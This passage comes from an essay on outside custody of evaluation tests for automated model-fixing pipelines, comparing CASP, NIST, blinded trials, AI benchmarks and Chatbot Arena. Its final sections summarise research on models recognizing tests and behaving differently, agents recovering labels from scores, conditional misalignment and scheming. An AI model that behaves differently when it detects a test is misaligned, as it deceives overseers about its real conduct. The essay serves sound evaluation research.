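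CASP takes all three powers away from the people who make the predictions. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratories from 15 countries suggested 103 structures for the 2024 round. The laboratories were presumably studying these proteins for their own reasons, not to make a prediction method look good or bad. The structures also have to stay secret only until the laboratories publish them. After that, they are no longer a blind test, and the next round uses new ones.

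CASP has partly separated running the evaluations from analysing the results. In the 2022 round, the assessors of three new categories, including RNA structure, ran the evaluations themselves with various software packages. For 2024, a central facility ran them following the assessors' advice, which left the assessors free to analyse the results, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

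A blind test can still include new proteins that resemble ones whose structures are already public. CASP also depends on a steady supply of protein structures that have been solved but not published. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be real users' later conversations, provided someone else collects them.

### Photographs that developers never see

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face-recognition programs all year round. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the agency never releases. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) used six sets of photographs, including police mugshots and pictures from self-service kiosks for travellers.

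Error rates depended heavily on the choice of photographs. With good portraits, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches through 12 million people. With kiosk photographs, which NIST added in 2020 to make the evaluation harder, even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20%. If NIST had tested the developers' programs only on a secret set of mugshots, it would have missed this weakness, however carefully it kept the secret and scored the results.

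NIST also controls what happens to the scores. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software. Most of NIST's face tests accept one submission per developer every four months. In Anthropic's August study, agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Scoring all the methods for one failure at NIST's rate would take about 50 years, so an automated pipeline could submit only its final version.

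The face tests continue under a new name. In 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported more than 350 algorithms in one of them.

In July 2026, NIST announced a similar programme for AI models, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which divides the powers differently. An outside organization brings a dataset that nobody else can access and decides what task the models perform on it. NIST then runs the models and, according to the *AITE Overview*, posts every submitted system's results with its developer's name. A school could in principle bring conversations in which pupils challenge a correct answer. The three tasks so far involve images of quantum devices, human genomes and public-safety events, and none tests a behaviour such as sycophancy. The *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to expect similar performance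 on new data and tasks.

### Assessors who don't know who got the drug

In clinical trials, an outside keeper often does only the scoring. The company paying for the trial still decides which drug to test and what to measure, but someone who doesn't know which patients received the drug judges how each patient is doing.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect of blinding by collecting trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports their results for outcomes that require some judgment. On yes/no outcomes, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), where a lower odds ratio means a more effective treatment. The corresponding ratio for the time until an event was 0.73. On continuous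 scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

To illustrate a ratio of 0.64, suppose half of the untreated patients get worse. If blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80, about 44% of the treated patients get worse, an improvement of 6 points. For the same treatment, an unblinded assessor with the average bias would find an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.64 ≈ 0.51, which means 34% get worse, an improvement of 16 points.

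Other studies found no such effect. When researchers pooled four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, practically no difference. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out that one large study that found no effect compared different trials, which may also have differed in other ways. Comparisons within the same trial avoid this problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from within-trial comparisons on yes/no outcomes as moderately certain, and the evidence from comparisons between trials as less certain.

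Cancer trials provide much evidence on outside scoring, because sponsors often pay for a central review, in which outside experts reread patients' scans without knowing who received which treatment. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* compared the two readings in 12 randomized trials with 4,915 patients. The readings differed little on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, and the differences rarely changed a trial's conclusion. But *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* reports that in trials without a control group, local doctors overestimated how often tumours shrank.

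These findings are compatible. Doctors judge tumour growth by written criteria, which leave less room for wishful thinking than a question such as whether a patient seems less depressed. In a randomized trial, a generous doctor may also be generous to both groups, so much of the error cancels out, which can't happen in a trial with only one group.

The same blinding is easy to add to a fixing pipeline. The developer mixes the answers from before and after the fix, removes the labels and gives them to the judge in random order. She can also replace a vague criterion ("is the model sycophantic?") with a narrower one ("did the model change its answer?"). The judge may still recognize the retrained model by its style, just as a doctor can sometimes tell from side effects who is taking the drug. We also can't infer from the medical results whether knowing which answers came after the fix biases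 a language model the way it would a doctor, but this would be easy to test by giving a judge the same answers with true, false and missing labels.

### Hidden prompts and a holdout without solutions

In machine learning, the best-known outside keeper is Kaggle, which keeps part of each competition's test private. It usually chooses that part at random, so the private cases are of the same kind as the public ones.

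The same is broadly true of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and MLCommons lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. MLCommons has all three powers, since it keeps the official prompts secret, runs the official test with its own evaluator, and decides on the hazards. But according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as MLCommons needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the practice test and the hidden test. A developer who trains on the practice prompts is training on prompts very similar to the hidden ones. Even a keeper who chooses the test independently can end up with one close to the training data if she publishes half of what she has collected.

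Developers can also take an online practice test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it uses the same private evaluator as the official test and a random half of the full prompt set. Developers may use the results internally but may not publish them under MLCommons' name. If a pipeline used the practice score to choose between versions of a fix, the practice test would be a validation set, and any prompts it shares with the official test would no longer be held out. With thousands of prompts, luck would add little to the official score, but a model could still adapt to the evaluator's tendencies, which are the same in both tests.

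OpenAI owned most of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, even though its own models were among those being tested. The research group Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until OpenAI presented its model o3 a month later. Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share them and had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

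In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check this. A company that agrees not to train on the problems can also still use scores on them to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This makes sense in mathematics, where finding the solution is the hard part, though a company could still train on similar problems. It wouldn't work for sycophancy, because a developer who has the test conversations can easily write the right replies herself. An outside keeper would have to keep the conversations secret too.

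OpenAI and Epoch AI also evaluated o3 separately, and their results differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools around the model or more computing time, or that the two evaluations used different problems (180 in one version, 290 in the other). Epoch AI now treats this version of the benchmark as old, but its page still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

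### Private attempts on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users ask a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The users supply the test items and do the scoring, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could still decide which of their scores the public saw. The operators let them test several models privately and publish only the best one's score. The paper counted 27 models that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

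To find out how much this helps, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or groups ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these margins come from 95% confidence intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's 27 models probably differed in quality, so part of any gain may have been real.

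Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' questions. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, when it was trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The benefit for other tasks was limited, so the model had largely adapted to this kind of test.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they disclose this. Their data end in April 2025, and the operators may have changed the rules since then. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private models, and limiting how many private models each developer can have at a time, for example to three. NIST's agreement for the face tests already had a version of the publication rule.

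### How custody fails

An outside keeper can reveal the test to the developer just by using it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every test prompt passes through them. Safety tests are especially easy to notice because thousands of requests for help with crimes would normally set off the developer's abuse detection. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) explains that the organization avoids setting off this detection through agreements with developers. These agreements probably also make it easier for a developer to tell which requests belong to the test.

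Google tried a technical solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, with partners including MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The account is Google's own and the pilot ran on Google's cloud, though the method is meant to provide cryptographic proof that both sides' data stay private. With a small open model, such as the Qwen model that A3 retrained, the developer can skip this setup and give the custodian the weights.

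Tests also become less useful over time. MLCommons cites a rating of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. AILuminate got 75, and MLCommons expects it to degrade too. During 2026, MLCommons has been building a system to replace prompts once they no longer distinguish between models. The system uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If prompts are replaced, the custodian has to run both the original and the fixed model on the same set, or a change in the prompts could look like a change in the model.

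MLCommons also wants more people to write prompts, including members of the public and volunteers from its member organizations. This should make the prompts more varied. But some of these organizations develop AI models, so MLCommons will have to make sure that the people who write the test don't work with the people who train models for it.

An outside keeper has to be paid. In *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023) call central review complex and costly, but they work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which have to pay for it. When xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. With FrontierMath, the funder owned the problems and controlled when the public learned of its role. The FrontierMath terms seem more worrying than the payment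 itself, although a keeper who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even under good terms.

A custodian may know too little about the failure to choose a good test for it. For example, sycophancy isn't among AILuminate's 12 hazards, so a good AILuminate score would be no evidence that a fix for sycophancy worked. The developer has to explain what went wrong, and if her description is too narrow, the custodian's test will probably be too narrow as well. It would be better to give the custodian the original conversation and any user complaints, without the pipeline's list of query categories.

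Outside testing also takes time. CASP runs every two years and NIST's face tests allow three submissions a year, while the agents in the August study trained a new version in about half an hour. A company that has found a dangerous failure in a model already in use can't reasonably wait months to release a fix. An outside keeper could prepare tests for common failures in advance, but not for a failure that nobody has seen before.

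Finally, a secret test can contain mistakes that few people are able to notice. In 2020, NIST removed images that did not belong in its mugshot tests, including tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and the measured miss rates of all the programs fell. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two of the 50 hardest FrontierMath problems, one because of an error in the automatic grader and the other because of an error in the problem itself.

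### What the Illinois audits will cover

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines large developers as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report.

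These are good rules for a custodian's independence, but the auditor has a different task. The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, and DLA Piper (2026) reads the Act the same way. The company writes its own framework, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the framework and met the section's other requirements. The audit provisions don't give the auditor the power to choose the tests, keep them secret or run them.

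An audit could still cover the choice of tests indirectly, but only if the company's framework promises that an outside body will choose the held-out test for every fix. The auditor would then have to report any material departure from that promise.

The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The audit would therefore not cover a fix for ordinary sycophancy, though it could well cover a fix for a model that evades control. The Act separately prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption might protect a developer who sincerely believed an inflated score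 from her own test. An auditor with the experiment logs could at least find out who chose that test and what results they had already seen.

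## Which safeguard removes which error, and who should do the choosing

Reading the logs doesn't make a test harder, and the other safeguards also leave some errors in place. In the table, "removes" means the safeguard eliminates the error if people apply it properly, and "reveals" means readers can see the error but it stays in the score. A dagger (†) marks an entry supported only by argument. The other entries are supported by some measurement, often from another field.

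| Error | Resampled splits | Log audit | Preregistration | Isolation | Outside custody | Fresh test after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test too close to the training data | No | Reveals† | No† | No† | Reduces | No† |
| Favourable split | Reveals | Reveals | Reduces | Reduces | Removes† | No† |
| Repeated scoring | No† | Reveals | Reduces† | Reduces | Removes | Removes |
| Shared judge | No† | Reveals† | No† | No† | Reduces | No† |
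| Model that recognizes tests | No† | Reveals a little | No† | No† | No | No† |

**Resampled splits** show how much the result depends on the split, but they all draw on the same pool of cases, and the same judge scores them. In materials science, holding out one chemical element at a time mostly produced easy tests. If the pipeline picks the version with the best average over many splits, its choice still depends partly on luck.

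**A log audit** caught many poor benchmark choices and selectively reported scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but also raised quite a few false alarms. The log also records the test categories and the judge, so a reader can see that both are close to the training data, but not how many points that closeness adds to the score. If the log includes the target model's reasoning, an auditor can search it for remarks about being tested, though models rarely make them.

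**Preregistration** stops the developer from picking a split after she has seen the results, and Registered Reports suggest that this matters when somebody checks the plan. A registered limit on attempts should reduce repeated scoring if somebody enforces it. But registering a close test with a related judge in advance doesn't fix the test's faults or change the prompts that the target model gets.

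**Isolation** keeps the agent from biasing the split, though the developers still can. In the Kaggle experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a fixed split with hidden labels led to much better final models. Isolation helps against repeated scoring only if the scores are hidden too, because Anthropic's agents recovered some labels from scores alone. It doesn't change the test's content or its judge, and the target model still has to read the test.

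**Outside custody**, with all three powers over the test, brings in cases that share fewer of the pipeline's assumptions. A3's sycophancy fix removed a much smaller share of failures on an outside benchmark than on its own test. A developer can't bias a split she doesn't draw, and if she can submit only one version, she can't pick the one that scored best by luck. The custodian can also choose an unrelated judge and hide from it which answers came after the fix, as in medical trials with blinded assessors. However, models can also recognize outsiders' tests as tests.

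**A fresh test**, made the same way as the old one after the model is final, removes the luck that came from scoring many versions on the old cases. The other errors remain because nothing else about the test has changed.

### People choose the tests and machines find the methods

Developers of automated researchers have mostly left the choice of tests to people. Chen and colleagues propose that a person picks or builds the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They propose this partly because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. In April, Anthropic also asked for evaluations that agents can't tamper with, and for people to inspect the results and the methods.

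There is good evidence for the part of this arrangement that lets agents choose their own direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let agents find their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. But the agents didn't choose the benchmarks in any run, so the study can't show that people are better at choosing them.

People seem to have time to choose the held-out tests. They would read 2,000 to 3,000 texts for ten failures, with four to six benchmarks per failure and about 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark, plus the texts from rejected benchmarks. One person could perhaps do this in a few weeks. A new failure without any benchmark takes longer, because somebody has to write the test first.

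### Errors that go together

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a reason to distrust automated safety research even when the agents are honest. They focus on estimating the probability that the next AI system is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), which is a larger judgment than whether one fix worked. Such an estimate combines many results whose errors may be correlated, because agents share weights, training data and training methods, human reviewers share biases, and a whole body of research can share a mistaken assumption.

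Suppose a fix is worthless, and each of ten tests has an 80% chance of revealing this. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. A developer who assumes independence will be far too confident, even though she has assessed each test correctly.

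Bowkis and colleagues also warn that once agents write their own metrics, a flaw in a metric spreads to all the work that optimizes for that metric. A3 already has this structure because it draws its test from the same pool as its training data.

The August study fits the worry about similar agents. In that study, 98% of the methods proposed against sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that the model had written itself. When five agents working on jailbreaks started from five different human ideas, their methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. These agents could read each other's results, so shared weights aren't the only possible explanation.

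The argument is weaker for ordinary sycophancy than for scheming. If a sycophancy fix fails, users will notice some of the failures and the developer can try again. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated attempts correct errors in most fields, but worry about cases where the first mistake could be catastrophic. They also say that human researchers make shared errors, so their argument supports using choosers who differ from one another, but doesn't by itself support choosing people over machines.

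### What the pipeline is good at

The arguments for letting the pipeline choose the test are its coverage, its speed and the information it already has about the failure. A3 generated 50 to 60 categories from a single example, probably more than a person would think of in an afternoon. Anthropic has also built a tool to find categories of user queries that reliably make a model act out of character. But even a long list can cover a narrow range of cases, and agents that converge on one kind of method may do the same when choosing tests.

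Speed matters when a faulty model is already in use, and people take days to write hundreds of conversations. That is a good reason to let the pipeline write cases. But a random draw takes a second whoever does it, so speed doesn't justify letting the pipeline choose which cases go into the test.

The pipeline also has information about which questions the target model gets wrong, which helps it write categories but can bias its choice among them. All three arguments therefore support using the pipeline as a source of test cases, but none requires it to select the test.

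### Whether a second agent counts as independent

A developer might have an agent from another company choose the test. This would be cheaper than hiring people, and the agent wouldn't share weights with the one fixing the model. But the two could still make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. After allowing for accuracy, this agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 7 points higher on a second leaderboard with 349 models. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, so two leading models from different companies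 may be less independent than one would expect.

Even independent models can agree on a wrong option if it is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. They measured how differently two models write by how well a compression program can exploit patterns common to their texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When selecting the second agent, a developer could therefore reduce shared errors, though not eliminate them, by choosing one that writes more differently from the first.

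These are closed questions, but an agent that designs a test has to come up with ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different families give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same in most of the 13 languages it tested. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues consider the original evidence too weak in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also passed the original study's similarity threshold, because they answered the same prompt. The original study's pairs still passed it two to three times as often.

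Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The rest used many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. A second agent asked for kinds of social pressure would probably start with the same ones as the first, the annoyed user and the user who claims expertise, so the developer should ask for many more and keep the unusual ones.

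She should also pool the agents' ideas instead of having them vote, because a good test category can go on the list even if only one agent thinks of it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

Using another company's model seems more useful for the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. In the translation tests in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a model did better on test material it had written itself, and its advantage grew when it was also the judge. An unrelated judge can still share a factual mistake with the target model. Kim and colleagues found that such shared mistakes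 lead judges to overrate less accurate models, so a sycophancy judge should get the correct answer with each question.

A second agent is therefore useful for suggesting categories and for judging. It can't replace a test custodian, because the developer still picks it, instructs it and decides whether to publish its result.

### A protocol for the sycophancy fix

In the following protocol, the pipeline can write test cases but can't select which ones go into the test. The sizes assume a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same category, as in the earlier calculation of effective sample size.

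1. The pipeline writes 120 query categories, about twice as many as A3 did.
2. An outside custodian gets the original conversation and users' complaints, but not the pipeline's list. With a few people and a model from another company, the custodian writes 120 further categories, one sentence each.
3. The developer registers the judge, the sampling rule and the thresholds for failure. A public random number then draws 24 of the pipeline's categories and 60 of the custodian's. The custodian deletes the 24 from everything the pipeline's agents can read and has conversations written for the 60. The other 60 stay sealed.
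4. The pipeline trains and tunes on its remaining 96 categories, apart from 24 that it picks as its own OOD test. It then commits to one version.
5. The custodian runs the untrained model and that version once on all three tests, with five harmful and five benign conversations per category. The judge gets the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them, and people check 200 of its marks.
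6. The custodian publishes all three results side by side, whatever they are.

Suppose the results are as follows. The first and last rows repeat the invented rates from the beginning.

| Test | Categories | Before | After | Improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline's own choice | 24 | 60% | 6% | 54 points | 7 points |
| Random draw from the pipeline's categories | 24 | 52% | 8% | 44 points | 8 points |
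| The custodian's categories | 60 | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 6 points |

The middle row separates the 34 points of overstatement into two errors. The pipeline's choice of split accounts for 10 points, and the narrowness of its categories accounts for the other 24. The 10 points could easily be due to chance, since their standard error is about 11, but the 24 points are about 2.5 standard errors from zero. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because the calculation treats the two models' results as independent although both models answer the same questions.

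The developer registers two conditions that the fix must meet to pass. The whole 95% confidence interval for the improvement on the custodian's test must lie above 10 points, and the whole interval for the rise in false positives must lie below 5 points. In the example, the first interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, so the fix narrowly fails, despite the 54-point improvement on the pipeline's own test. For false positives, a rise from 1% to 2% would pass and one from 1% to 3% would just fail.

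The pipeline's test can fail as well. If the whole interval for the overstatement lies above 10 points, the developer should report that test's result only alongside one from an outside test. Here the interval runs from about 16 to 52 points.

A smaller test could confirm only large improvements. If the custodian used six categories of 20 harmful queries, as in A3, the standard error would be 16 points, and an improvement would have to exceed about 41 points to pass.

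The custodian's 600 conversations would take about 50 hours at five minutes each and cost $7,500 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid. After a failure, the developer can try again on the 60 sealed categories, but a third attempt needs new ones. If a harmful model is already in use, the developer can release the fix at once with the pipeline's own score, labelled as provisional, and publish the custodian's result when it arrives.

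### When the model recognizes the test

Even this protocol measures how the model behaves in a test, and models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts from tests from 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

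The models also recognized tests written by outsiders. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of the StrongREJECT transcripts as tests, however the question was worded. Chen and colleagues hid this jailbreak benchmark from their agents, but their target model was much smaller and may not recognize it. Li and colleagues also treat their own scores as an upper limit, because a model may not identify a test unless someone asks it to.

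A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if the model then behaves differently. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this by adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The bias under study fell greatly in almost all the models tested. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), where some users signalled which answer they preferred, 11 of 15 models treated the conversation as a test less than 5% of the time. That situation is close to sycophancy, so recognition may be less of a problem in sycophancy tests.

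But a model can register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell test prompts from real ones by the internal activity of all six open models they examined, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of recognition. In the two models they followed through training, the internal difference became clearer after supervised finetuning, the kind of training A3 uses. A3's training is much smaller in scale, so its fixes may not have this effect. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. An independent custodian could be unable to assess a model for the same reason.

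A fix can also depend on context even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned (for example, harmful advice or hostility to people). When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect. A sycophancy fix could fail similarly if the model learned to stand firm only in conversations like the generator's. The custodian's held-out test should therefore include the setting in which users first reported the failure.

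The custodian can at least measure the problem by rerunning part of the test with a note telling the model that it is being evaluated. If the failure rate drops, the model behaves better when told it is in a test, and the published improvement may not hold for real users. If the rate stays the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognized the test without the note.

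The most direct check is to compare the failure rate on the test with the rate in conversations after release. With 300 real conversations in which different users wrongly challenge a correct answer, a failure rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. A higher rate after release wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, because real users ask about other topics and push in other ways. It would still show that the test had made the fix look better than it is.
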